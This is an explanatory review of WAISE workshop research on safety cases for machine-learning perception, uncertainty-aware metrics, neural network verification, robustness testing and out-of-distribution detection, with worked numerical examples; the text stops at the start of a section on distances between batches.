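# Neural network verification, robustness and uncertainty research at the WAISE workshop

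## What WAISE is and how a test result becomes safety evidence

The International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE) is a yearly research meeting on building AI systems that do not harm people and on showing that they do not. It runs alongside SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, reliability and security that dates from 1979, and its papers appear in that conference's workshop volumes. The first edition took place in Västerås, Sweden, in September 2018. Its organisers were Huascar Espinoza of the French research institute CEA LIST, Orlando Avila-García of Atos, Rob Alexander of the University of York and Andreas Theodorou of the University of Bath. Their call for papers, WAISE's *First International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2018), covered a very wide range of topics, from runtime monitoring and safety standards to machine ethics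 and the trolley problem. WAISE's *Call for Contributions* (2024) no longer included the trolley problem, but it did include formal methods and large language models, which the first call had not.

At least three members of the programme committee review each paper, and they know who wrote it. Full papers can be up to 12 pages long and position papers up to 6, so a typical contribution has room for one idea and a small experiment. The ninth WAISE is scheduled for 22 September 2026 in Valencia (SafeComp, 2026).

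The dblp bibliography lists 17 WAISE papers in *37th SAFECOMP Workshops 2018*, 13 in the 2019 volume, 11 in 2020, 10 in 2021, 7 in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 11 in 2024. The table of contents of Törngren, Gallina and colleagues' *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2025 Workshops* (2025) lists at least nine more. About a third of these roughly 90 papers (27 to 36, depending on how strictly one reads the titles) concern formal verification of networks, robustness, detecting unfamiliar inputs or estimating uncertainty. These subjects accounted for more than half of the seven papers in 2022. The other papers in the series cover ethics, regulation, patterns for safety arguments and, lately, language models as tools for hazard analysis.

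### Why a trained network does not fit older practice

Safety engineers have traditionally inspected and tested software against a written specification of what the code must do for each kind of input. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronics in cars, therefore deals with random hardware failures and systematic faults. But a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images can run exactly as programmed, on faultless hardware, and still miss a person.

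Nobody can write the missing specification, either. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) note in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, a WAISE paper from Bosch and the University of York, that developers use machine learning precisely because they cannot spell out the function, so they show the network examples instead. Burton and Herd (2023) explain in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, a journal article outside WAISE, that a computer receives an image as a grid of pixel values, and "pedestrian" is not a property of any of them. The system's intended behaviour is therefore richer than anything people have written down, a mismatch known as the semantic gap.

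Burton and colleagues describe several ways in which a trained function can fall short without any coding error. Dangerous situations are rare, so the training data may hardly contain them, and the world may change over time so that the data no longer match it. A change to the image that a human would barely notice can flip the output while the network's confidence stays high. The lenses, image filters and buffers in the vehicle may differ from those in the training set-up, and the network may have come to depend on quirks of that set-up. A second standard, ISO 21448, does cover hazards that arise from the limits of sensors and algorithms rather than from faults, but in 2019 it still focused on driver assistance, where a human remains in charge.

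Engineers can make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Safety evidence is a test result, proof or measurement that supports a stated claim in that argument. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the makers intend the system to work. A detection rate of 98% becomes safety evidence only once somebody has stated which claim it supports, in which domain, and why it supports that claim.

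### From a hazard to a number and back

Burton and colleagues' main example is an automated car that has to recognise pedestrians, including people partly hidden by street furniture or a pushchair. The hazard is that the car hits one of them. This hazard leads to a requirement on the vehicle, which in turn leads to a requirement on the network, which is only one of several components.

Burton and colleagues write the network's requirement as a safety contract, made up of assumptions $A$ about the environment and guarantees $G$ that the network must meet whenever the assumptions hold. In their example, the assumption is that obstacles may hide part of a pedestrian. The network must detect a person of at least a certain size in pixels with C% of the body hidden, miss fewer than FN% and wrongly report fewer than FP% per frame, and place its boxes within a set number of pixels of the true position.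 They leave these values open. A sensible value for FN depends on the rest of the car, for instance on whether another sensor would detect the same person.

The formal version starts from the strongest possible claim, that the network $M$ agrees with a specification $S$ on every input $i$ in the input domain $I$:

$$\forall i \in I:\ M(i) = S(i)$$

Since no complete $S$ exists, the contract takes its place:

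$$\forall i \in I \wedge A(i):\ G(i, M(i))$$

A perception network will break even this now and then, so the claim becomes one about probability. The guarantees must hold with a probability $\rho$ above a threshold, the ContractPerformance. (The paper's formula attaches the probability to each input separately, which is odd, because for a fixed input a trained network either meets the guarantee or fails it. The text around it makes clear that the probability runs over all inputs that satisfy the assumptions.)

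Testing enters only now. Let $E(s)$ be a measurement on a sample $s$ of inputs, in the simplest case the share of tests that the network passes. The measurement contributes to the safety case if

$$E(s) > \text{MeasurementTarget} \ \Rightarrow\ \rho(G) > \text{ContractPerformance}$$

The left side is something that a developer can observe. The right side is what the safety case needs, and nobody can observe it directly. All the difficulty sits in the arrow. Nothing in the formula restricts how the developer picks $s$, beyond the condition that it satisfies the assumptions, so an easy sample would do as well as a hard one. Burton and colleagues deal with this by marking six "assurance claim points" (ACPs), places where the argument needs a further argument about confidence. Two of them concern the training process and the training data. The other four connect the hazard to the test result:

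| Step | Pedestrian example | What must hold for the steps to connect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | The car hits a partly hidden person | The assumptions about the operational design domain and the neighbouring components are valid (ACP1) |
| Requirement on the vehicle | The car recognises such a person in time | A network that meets its guarantees is good enough for the vehicle to meet this requirement (ACP2) |
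| Measurable property of the network | Fewer than FN% misses per frame with C% of the body hidden | The test data can expose the relevant faults and represent the input domain (ACP5) |
| Test result | Share of tests passed on images that include hidden people | The measurement goes together with real performance and extends to inputs that nobody tested (ACP6) |

The second row remains hard. *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton, 2025), which comes from outside WAISE, counts systematically specifying such requirements among the most significant challenges in the field.

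For the third row, Burton and colleagues trained a small image network, SqueezeNet, on CityPersons, a set of street photographs with marked pedestrians. They then searched for feature maps (the intermediate images that the network's layers compute) that respond to the lower half of the body. On 383 test images from Munich, they compared ordinary pictures with pictures in which they had masked the lower 50% of every detected pedestrian. A map counted as active if its mean value in the lower part of the pedestrian's box exceeded its mean over the whole image. The ten maps in their results were active for 80% to 85% of the unmasked pedestrians and 5% to 25% of the masked ones.

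So parts of the network depend heavily on seeing legs, and a pushchair hides legs. A test set with plenty of "occluded pedestrians" might contain mostly people behind one another or cut off at the side, and a good pass rate on it would then conceal the problem. This is a reason not to trust the pass rate alone, but it is weaker as evidence of danger. The maps were chosen because they respond to lower bodies, so they unsurprisingly stop responding when the lower body disappears, and the paper gives no miss rate for masked pedestrians. In the one masked picture it includes, the network still detects the woman, though it also mistakes a road sign for a person.

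They nevertheless conclude that existing ways of evaluating such networks yield evidence "of only limited value" for a safety case. Test data tend to share the biases of the training data and provide little information about robustness. Other methods address other parts of the contract. Formal verification proves a property for every input in a defined region rather than only for a sample, though someone must still choose the region. Detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from the training data, helps to check during operation whether the assumptions $A$ still hold. Uncertainty wrappers and conformal prediction quantify how far to trust an individual output.

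### Doubt about the measured figure

Even if the test set is a fair sample, the pass rate comes from a finite number of tests, so treating it as exact in a safety case overstates the evidence. In the WAISE paper *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) address this uncertainty, along with uncertainty about how a metric relates to a safety requirement and what its target value should be. They use Subjective Logic, a calculus that represents belief in a claim separately from lack of evidence, to express what the evidence supports.

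The general formulas of the calculus, as *Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (2018) sets them out, start from counts. If $n_x$ independent observations had outcome $x$, the belief in $x$ and the uncertainty are

$$b_x = \frac{n_x}{s}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{s}$$

where $K$ is the number of possible outcomes and $s$, in the absence of prior knowledge, is the number of observations plus $K$. Beliefs and uncertainty add up to one.

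Suppose a detector finds 98 pedestrians in 100 independent encounters. There are two outcomes, found and missed, so $s = 102$. Belief in "found" is 98/102, about 0.961, belief in "missed" is 2/102, about 0.020, and the remaining 0.020 is uncertainty. The same counts define a probability distribution over the true detection rate (a beta distribution with parameters 99 and 3), and 95% of it lies above a cautious bound of roughly 94%. If the detector had found 9,800 pedestrians in 10,000 encounters, the uncertainty would be 0.0002 and the cautious bound about 97.8%. If the contract requires 97%, both tests pass on the measured rate of 98%, but only the larger one passes on the cautious bound.

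Herd and Burton (2024) applied the idea to measured data in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, a closely related paper from a different conference. They also added secondary evidence, such as the model's calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matches its actual success rate. In one of their examples, published by the research organisation Fraunhofer, the model's measured recall (the share of real objects it finds) was 98%. The conservative estimate was 96%, and accounting for calibration lowered it to about 95%. This raised the estimated miss rate from 2% to about 5%. Their experiments suggest that single figures tend to overestimate performance.

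The correction accounts for sample size and, in the extended version, some known defects of the model, but it requires counts from independent observations. Ten thousand consecutive video frames of the same few people amount to far fewer than 10,000 encounters. A large sample from the wrong city also produces an unjustifiably low uncertainty. One partial remedy is to keep counting after release. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), also from outside WAISE, uses the same calculus to update confidence in a safety argument while the system operates.

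### A benchmark score and a safety score

A precise figure can also measure the wrong thing. Object detectors are usually scored by average precision. In the AP50 variant, a predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half, and every pedestrian counts equally, whether far off on a pavement or about to step in front of the car. Another WAISE paper, *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2024), applies both this kind of score and a safety-focused one to the same detector.

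They trained a standard detector, RetinaNet, on one driving dataset and ran it on another, Argoverse 1.1, where its AP50 was 0.35 on the training split and 0.34 on the validation split. They then used positions, speeds and lane maps to find the pedestrians whose path could cross the car's, and computed the time to collision. In 17 of the resulting 142 pedestrian tracks, the detector failed when a possible collision was less than two seconds away, either missing the person entirely or drawing a box that overlapped the true one by less than half.

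Neither figure can be worked out from the other. An AP50 of 0.34 looks poor, but it would look equally poor if every miss were a distant figure behind a parked car. A detector with a far better score could still fail in those same 17 encounters. For the safety case the 17 matter more, because they sit much closer to the hazard. (They are no guide to how good detectors can be. Lyssenko and colleagues deliberately did not tune theirs for top performance, since they wanted a variety of failures to study.)

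One of their tracks shows the kind of failure that an average hides. The detector first found the pedestrian 2.5 seconds before a possible collision and lost the person again at about 2.25 seconds. To catch such cases they propose a metric, c-flow, that relies on optical flow, the apparent motion of pixels between two successive images. A pedestrian who is really there should move smoothly, so a sudden jump in the flow suggests an occlusion or some other difficulty. For a window of recent images they take the median horizontal flow inside the pedestrian's box, fit a straight line through these values and add up the deviations from the line as $\varepsilon$. With $\Delta d$ as the change in the box's diagonal between the last two images, and after normalising both quantities,

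$$\text{c-flow} = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\Delta d}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Values near 1 should go with correct detections and values near 0 with misses. The printed formula cannot be taken literally, because signed deviations from an ordinary least-squares line always sum to zero, so $\varepsilon$ presumably uses their absolute size. Even then, a large $\varepsilon$ pushes the sigmoid towards one half rather than zero unless the normalisation shifts it. Lyssenko and colleagues report that the metric separates correct detections from critical misses for most pedestrians near the car.

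The true box isn't available on the road, so the method estimates it by extrapolating from earlier detections. It needs at least two detections in the last five frames. The method can therefore warn that the detector has lost a pedestrian, but it can't warn about a pedestrian the detector never found.

### Whether any such argument can convince

Given this many weak links, some specialists doubt that anyone can make a convincing safety argument for functions as complex as camera-based obstacle detection, and Burton and Herd acknowledge that the debate is significant. They borrow the economist Frank Knight's distinction between decisions under risk, where the probabilities are known, and decisions under uncertainty, where they are not. Safety assurance tries to turn decisions under uncertainty into decisions under risk. Sceptics argue that this can't be done in open traffic, because no one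 can model the environment completely, the industry hasn't agreed on which test methods suffice, and the formal schemes for calculating confidence in an argument need input values that are partly matters of judgement.

Burton and Herd reply that the doubt may lie in the stated context, in the evidence or in the inference from evidence to claim, and that engineers can look for each weakness and treat it separately. They want quantitative evidence alongside qualitative argument, with continual revision after deployment as new gaps are found. They also ask which applications and techniques allow a safety argument, rather than whether one is possible at all. One example is a 2021 safety case by Burton and other colleagues, which Burton and Herd regard as convincing and comprehensive. It concerned a simple function and a simple learning method, chosen so that the developers could establish the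 relevant properties of the model and environment with high certainty.

That precedent rebuts the claim that machine learning always rules out a safety argument. It helps little with cameras in city traffic, where nobody can establish those properties with high certainty, and the sceptics still have the stronger case there. Revising the argument after deployment does not solve this, because the decision to release comes first. The argument has to be strong enough at release, or the makers have to shrink the operational design domain until it is.

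## Formal verification and robustness to changed inputs

Unlike a pass rate, a formal proof does not depend on having drawn a lucky sample. The program that searches for one, called a verifier, takes a trained network $f$, a condition $P$ that picks out a set of inputs, and a condition $Q$ that the outputs must meet. It then has to decide, in the notation of Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, whether

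$$\forall x:\ P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

A verifier returns a proof or a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies $P$ but produces an output that violates $Q$. If it runs out of time or precision, it returns "unknown", which is not evidence either way.

The oldest benchmark in the field is ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise an aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft, and picks one of five advisories: a strong or weak turn to either side, or "clear of conflict". The engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties for it. The third requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The verifier takes this property as an interval for each measurement and one constraint on the output.

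Nobody can write such intervals for "a pedestrian" in terms of pixels. The usual substitute is local robustness around a known example $\hat{x}$, which requires that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output:

$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \le \epsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \|f(\hat{x}) - f(x)\| \le \delta$$

An adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong, is a counterexample to this kind of property.

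Size is the main obstacle to verification. Many networks consist of ReLUs, units that keep positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Each ReLU has two modes, so 20 of them have about a million combinations. Verifiers do not list every combination, but the problem is NP-hard, and every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case. A faster approach estimates the range of values each layer can produce from the whole input set. Each layer adds some overestimation, and after many layers the range may be too wide to prove anything.

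In the 2025 review *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues find that both approaches fail on deep networks when used alone. Tools that combine them have verified properties of networks with up to tens of thousands of ReLUs, including some networks that take full-size photographs as input. When the ranges are too wide, these tools split the problem into smaller cases, and the number of cases can again grow exponentially.

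### Proving a property on a smaller network

One way around the size problem is to shrink the network before verifying it. Fateh Boudardara, Abderraouf Boussif, Pierre-Jean Meyer and Mohamed Ghazel do this in *Interval Weight-Based Abstraction for Neural Network Verification*, which dblp lists among the 2022 WAISE papers. They merge several neurons into one whose weights are intervals instead of single numbers. In *Safety verification of AI models and other AI works at ESTAS lab*, Meyer (2024) gives the group's rule for increasing activation functions that are symmetric about zero, such as tanh. The incoming weight becomes an interval that covers the original weights, and the outgoing weight becomes the sum of the original absolute values.

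A made-up network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 shows how this works. Two hidden neurons compute $\tanh(0.5x)$ and $\tanh(0.7x)$, and the output is

$$y = 1 \cdot \tanh(0.5x) + 2 \cdot \tanh(0.7x)$$

The original network's output runs from 0 to about 1.67. The merged neuron has the incoming weight $[0.5, 0.7]$ and the outgoing weight $1 + 2 = 3$, so the smaller network's output runs from 0 to $3 \cdot \tanh(0.7)$, or about 1.81. For any $x$, both original neurons produce values between $\tanh(0.5x)$ and $\tanh(0.7x)$, so their weighted sum lies between $3 \cdot \tanh(0.5x)$ and $3 \cdot \tanh(0.7x)$. Every output of the original network is therefore also a possible output of the smaller one, so if the smaller network can never exceed 1.9, the original can't either.

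A property can hold for the original network but fail for the merged one. The original's output also stays below 1.7, but the merged network's doesn't, so a verifier would return a counterexample that never occurs in the original. Precision drops quickly when the merged neurons differ. If the first incoming weight were −0.5 instead of 0.5, the original's output would range from 0 to about 0.75, while the merged network's would range from −1.39 to 1.81. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019), from outside WAISE, handles these false counterexamples by undoing some of the merges and running the verifier again. In the worst case, the verifier has to check the full network.

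Meyer describes the result as less computation in exchange for more conservative answers. The earlier *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* also used interval weights and found a similar trade-off between computation time and precision. A smaller network is not automatically easier to verify, because the verifier must now handle weights that are intervals. According to Meyer's comparison, one common technique's running time grows linearly for ordinary networks but exponentially for networks with uncertain weights, where it gives looser bounds or does not run at all. The group's own technique handles uncertain weights better, but in 2024 combining it with the merged networks was still future work.

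An assessor who relies on a proof also has to trust the program that produced it. Some verifiers therefore write out a proof that a second, simpler program can check. Elboher, Isac and colleagues point out in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* that such verifiers could not handle abstraction, which makes larger networks tractable by replacing them with smaller ones. They propose producing one proof that the small network has the property and another that the small network covers the original's behavior.

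### Limiting a network's sensitivity

Developers can also build the network so that its output cannot change quickly. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the smallest number $\gamma$ for which

$$\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\| \le \gamma \, \|x_1 - x_2\|$$

holds for all pairs of inputs. Suppose a fault detector raises an alarm when its output exceeds 0.5, and its output is now 0.1. It is 0.4 away from the threshold. With a constant of 2, an input change smaller than 0.2 moves the output by less than $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, so it cannot trigger the alarm. No search through the inputs is necessary.

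Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so in practice engineers use an upper bound. A loose bound is still safe but gives a weaker guarantee. If the best available bound were 8 rather than 2, the guarantee would shrink from 0.2 to 0.05. This is why *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) stresses tight bounds.

Gupta, Kaakai and colleagues (2022) brought this idea to WAISE in *Safe Design of Stable Neural Networks for Fault Detection in Small UAVs*. Their networks detect, in real time, faults in the position of a small drone's elevons, the hinged surfaces that control its pitch and roll. The researchers measure a trained network's stability by its Lipschitz constant and add spectral normalization during design to make it more stable. Spectral normalization limits how much each layer can magnify a difference between two inputs.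 The layers' factors multiply, so three layers with a factor of 3 each guarantee only that the network's constant is at most 27, while a factor of 1.26 each lowers that bound to about 2.

Limiting the Lipschitz constant reduces accuracy. If readings from a healthy and a faulty elevon differ by only 0.1, and the detector's output has to move by 0.8 to tell them apart, the detector needs a constant of at least 8. A limit of 2 would make it very stable but unable to detect that fault. Gupta and colleagues report that their constrained networks keep a high level of performance, and they describe a trade-off between accuracy and stability. For a safety case, the relevant measure is the number of extra missed faults, which overall accuracy can hide if faults are rare.

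The constraint has since become easier to impose. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) builds networks from layers that cannot amplify differences and sets the bound for the whole network with a single number. The bound still treats the input as one vector, although a change of 0.2 might be ordinary noise in one sensor and physically impossible in another. The guarantee therefore means little until someone relates it to the real sensors.

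### A proof about the safety argument

Formal methods can also check the safety argument for a network. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, a paper for WAISE 2022, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) do this for a pedestrian detector that draws boxes around people in camera images.

The overlap score behind metrics such as AP50 is the area shared by the predicted and labelled boxes divided by the total area they cover. If the labelled box around a person is 10 pixels wide and 20 high, a predicted box that covers only its left 7 columns scores 0.70 but leaves part of the person outside. A 15 by 30 box around the whole person scores only 0.44. If the car's motion planner adds no safety margin and never enters a predicted box, the second prediction is safe and the first is not. Cheng and colleagues therefore call a detection safe only if the predicted box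 strictly contains the labelled one.

Their safety measure enlarges the predicted boxes without changing the network. For every training image in which the predicted box fails to cover the label, they compute how much wider and taller the box would have to be. In their example, the required factors are 1.9, 1.8 and 1.0 for width and 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0 for height. They keep the largest of each, and during operation an extra processing step makes every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high. This more than doubles the box's area, so a car using the measure would presumably brake or swerve for people who are not in its way. The measure also doesn't help when the network misses a pedestrian entirely, because there is no box to enlarge.

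The first version of the argument for this measure has a goal and two supporting claims. Cheng and colleagues translated all three into logic. Below, $T$ is the training data, $O$ the operational design domain, $N(d)$ the network's box for image $d$, and $g$ the enlargement.

| Claim in words | Claim in logic |
| --- | --- |
| Goal: in operation, the enlarged box covers the pedestrian | $\forall d \in O:\ \text{Cover}(g(N(d)), \text{person}(d))$ |
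| On the training data, the enlarged box covers the label | $\forall d \in T:\ \text{Cover}(g(N(d)), \text{label}(d))$ |
| The training data faithfully represent the operational design domain | Any relation between the network's output and the image that holds for all $d \in T$ also holds for all $d \in O$ |

The goal does not follow from the evidence, because nothing in the argument connects the labels to the people they mark. If an annotator drew a box that cut off someone's arm, the enlarged box could cover the label and still miss the arm. Cheng and colleagues had to add the claim that every training label contains its pedestrian, and the rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. They then derived the goal using PVS, an interactive theorem prover.

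The missing claim also matters for attempts to quantify confidence. Several published methods use rules from Dempster-Shafer theory, a calculus for merging evidence, to combine confidence in the individual claims. Someone with 100% confidence in both original claims might conclude that the goal is 100% certain, although it could be false. Cheng and colleagues infer that such a number is at most an upper bound until someone shows that the goal follows from the claims.

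I would be easy to read too much into the finished proof, because the claim about representative data is far too strong.

The condition covers every conceivable relation, including "this image is in the training data", which is true of all training images. Taken literally, it implies that the car will never meet an image outside its training set. Cheng and colleagues call the condition extremely strong and plan to replace it with measurable evidence. The proof does give the developers a complete list of what they still have to show. Auditing the labels is tedious but feasible, while showing that the data represent the road is the same open problem that Burton and colleagues had in 2019.

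A position paper at WAISE 2020 proposed using rules extracted from a trained network as a more readable kind of evidence, and illustrated this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An engineer can compare a rule directly with the requirements, which is impossible with thousands of weights. But if a rule only approximates the network, someone also has to show how closely the two agree before the rule can serve as evidence about the network.

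### Robustness measured by testing

When a formal proof isn't feasible, developers can change the inputs and measure the effect. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, tested reinforcement learning policies this way. These policies learn to act through trial and reward, and the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 points. Behzadan and Hsu trained a second agent to interfere with the policy, then measured the fewest interventions it needed to cause the greatest loss and how much damage it could do with a fixed number of interventions.

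Behzadan and Hsu compared policies from three standard algorithms, DQN, PPO2 and A2C. On average, 7 to 9 interventions lowered each policy's score by about 490 points. With five interventions, DQN lost about 463 points, PPO2 268 and A2C 224, so whether the policies look equally fragile depends on the number of interventions allowed. The results also depend on how good the attacker is. An attack that succeeds with seven interventions shows that seven are enough, but a better attacker might need fewer. On the other hand, Behzadan and Hsu assumed that every intervention succeeds, which favors the attacker.

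Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Aerial Navigation*, tested robustness to unintentional changes. A simulated drone had to fly through eight gates on a circular track with an 8-metre radius, for up to four laps (32 gates). One network compresses the camera image into a probability distribution over a few features, and a second turns those features into speed commands. The baseline draws one sample from the distribution and uses one control network. Their method uses five control networks and draws one, three or five samples, so that uncertainty about the image carries over into the command. They then moved the gates at random.

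| Control policy | Gates passed, regular track | Moderate displacement | Larger displacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 32 | 12 | 7 |
| Five networks, one sample | 32 | 16 | 10 |
| Five networks, three samples | 32 | 20 | 13 |
| Five networks, five samples | 32 | 20 | 17 |

All four policies are perfect on the regular track, so a test under nominal conditions would not have separated them. On the hardest track, using several control networks raised the average from 7 gates to 10, and drawing more samples raised it to 17, but the best policy still failed to finish the course. These results come from early simulations, and Arnez and colleagues warn that the sampling may be too slow for real-time use.

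Two papers that dblp lists for WAISE 2023 bring testing closer to industrial practice: *AIMOS: Metamorphic Testing of AI*, by Augustin Lemesle, Aymeric Varasse, Zakaria Chihani and Dominique Tachet, and *Evaluating and Increasing Segmentation Robustness in CARLA*, by Venkatesh Thirugnana Sambandham, Konstantin Kirchheim and Frank Ortmeier.

AIMOS is a tool for metamorphic testing, which checks how two outputs relate to each other instead of comparing each with a correct answer. For example, if an aircraft approaches from the mirror-image angle, the advised turn should be mirrored too. The tester specifies a transformation of the input and the change it should cause in the output, and needs no labels. CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* describes two applications. For the carmaker Renault, AIMOS ranked weld-inspection models by their robustness to blur and poor exposure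 in photographs of rear axles. For Airbus, it ran the mirror test on 45 ACAS Xu networks. Of these, 42 were more than 95% stable, and the other three were 60% to 70% stable.

*CAISAR* (2022), which describes a verification platform that AIMOS accompanies, summarizes the ACAS Xu result as a low but noticeable sensitivity. That summary is fair for the networks as a group, but not for an aircraft that relies on one of the three weak ones. A network that passes the test may still be wrong, because two mirrored turns can both lead into the intruder's path.

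Sambandham and colleagues use CARLA, a driving simulator, to study segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as road or person. Simulation lets testers vary the conditions at will, but someone must then show that the results carry over to real cameras. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), from outside WAISE, examines whether results on artificially degraded photographs carry over to real conditions. Across many segmentation models, performance on street images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption correlated with performance on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken in adverse conditions. This correlation helps developers choose between models, but it does not show how often the chosen model will fail in real fog, because two sets of scores can correlate well and still differ greatly in level.

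### From stable outputs to a safe system

A proof of local robustness for every image in a large dataset covers only a small region around each image. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that specifications use these regions in place of the inputs a network will receive in operation, because nobody has a precise mathematical definition of those inputs. An image of a pedestrian in an unfamiliar coat, or of the same street an hour later, differs from every stored image by far more than a slight change to its pixels, so it falls outside the proof however many regions the proof covers. Local robustness also does not guarantee correctness, since a network that fails to detect a person throughout a region still satisfies the property.

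The proof may not apply to the program in the car. Verifiers usually analyse a version of the network converted to a standard file format, and they may calculate with exact real numbers where the deployed program rounds. Cordeiro and colleagues cite reported discrepancies between such versions. They also note that the standard specification language has no formally defined meaning, and that the one-line robustness formula takes a couple of thousand lines in it for a single small image. A human reviewer can hardly check that such a file states the intended property.

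Fink and colleagues describe a workflow that recent standards recommend for deciding which property to verify. A safety engineer derives requirements from a risk analysis, a control engineer turns them into a concrete specification, and a formal methods expert encodes it for the tool. The three use different vocabularies, misunderstandings are common, and the process often takes several rounds. It works best when the requirement is already numerical, such as "the temperature must never go above 60°C".

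A 2019 WAISE paper argued that a complete specification for perception may be impossible, but that partial ones are typically possible and developers can use them throughout a network's development. The mirror rule in AIMOS, local robustness and the requirement that a box contain the whole person are all partial specifications in this sense, and each rules out one kind of failure. Ruling out specific failures seems the most realistic role for verification in a safety case, provided that the case also states which hazards no property covers. The verifier can't identify those hazards, because it only checks the properties it is given.

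For a system that acts repeatedly, even a complete specification of single decisions would not cover their combined effect. The third ACAS Xu property rules out one bad advisory at one moment, but whether the two aircraft miss each other depends on a sequence of advisories and on how both aircraft respond. Fink and colleagues report that most methods for such feedback loops only prove what happens within a limited number of steps, and that most general-purpose tools for these loops do not scale to networks with many parameters. The figure of tens of thousands of ReLUs applies to a network considered in isolation.

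## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Proofs and robustness tests cover inputs that somebody chose in advance. In operation, a network also receives inputs that nobody chose, and an ordinary classifier has no way to reply "none of these". It computes a raw score $l_k$ for each class it knows and turns the scores into percentages with the softmax formula:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

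The percentages depend only on the differences between the raw scores. For example, a classifier with two classes, trains and people, gives 99.3% for "train" when the raw scores are 8 for "train" and 3 for "person". It also gives 99.3% when the scores are −3 and −8, although the picture may resemble neither class. The percentage therefore shows which known class fits best but doesn't show whether any of them fits.

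*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from the University of York (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), describes how operating data drift away from training data. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. In a semantic shift, the classes or their definitions change. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input can lie outside or inside the operational design domain. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may also be one the network never learned.

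A runtime monitor computes a score for each input, or for a batch of recent inputs, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The alarm triggers a fallback, such as slowing down or calling a human operator. Researchers usually evaluate the score by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. The WAISE methods differ mainly in what they compare the new input with.

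### Gaps in the training data

A paper at the first WAISE in 2018 compared new inputs with boxes drawn around the training data. The method rescales every feature to between 0 and 1 and uses boxes whose sides are parallel to the axes. Checking whether an input lies in a box takes at most two comparisons per feature, so even a very small computer can do it during operation.

Some of the boxes are deliberately chosen to contain no data. To find them, the search starts at a random point and stretches a box along each feature until it meets a value that occurs in the data. It then expands all sides together, stopping each one when it reaches a sample, and repeats the process from new starting points. In the Iris dataset of flower measurements, it found no flowers with a third measurement above 0.15 and a fourth below 0.38. That empty box fills about a third of the space. An operating input well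 inside an empty box, or outside the range of the training data, may indicate distribution shift.

For batches, the method builds nested boxes that contain 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the training data, then counts how many new inputs fall into each layer. Suppose 100 new inputs fall into the five layers, counting the space outside the largest box, as 10, 12, 15, 23 and 40. If nothing had changed, each layer would get about 20. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences divided by the expected counts:

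$$\chi^2 = \frac{10^2 + 8^2 + 5^2 + 3^2 + 20^2}{20} = 29.9$$

A value above 9.5 would occur by chance in only 5% of cases, so the monitor would report a shift. It would miss a shift that moved the inputs to the opposite side of the same layer, because the counts would stay the same.

The tests used Iris, handwritten digits recorded as pen coordinates, and a set of forest measurements. Random samples of the training data did not routinely trigger the alarm, while inputs with random or mixed-up feature values did. The paper describes these tests as extremely simple, and real shifts are usually subtler. The digits were scaled so that each one touched the edges of its frame, which put every sample on the boundary of the space. The largest empty box therefore covered the entire interior, and a monitor using it could wrongly flag a valid digit that stopped short of the edges.

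Boxes also become too wide to represent a neighbourhood as the number of features grows. With 10,000 evenly spread samples, a box that should contain ten of them covers 3% of each feature's range if there are two features, and 65% if there are 16. The method also assumes that the features are unconnected, which is false for the pixels of an image. It is much better suited to auditing tabular sensor data than to monitoring a camera.

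In such an audit, the boxes can show where more testing is needed. One box in the digit data contained over 57% of all the sixes and no other digit, but filled less than 0.5% of the space, so random test inputs would almost never land there.

### Distances between batches

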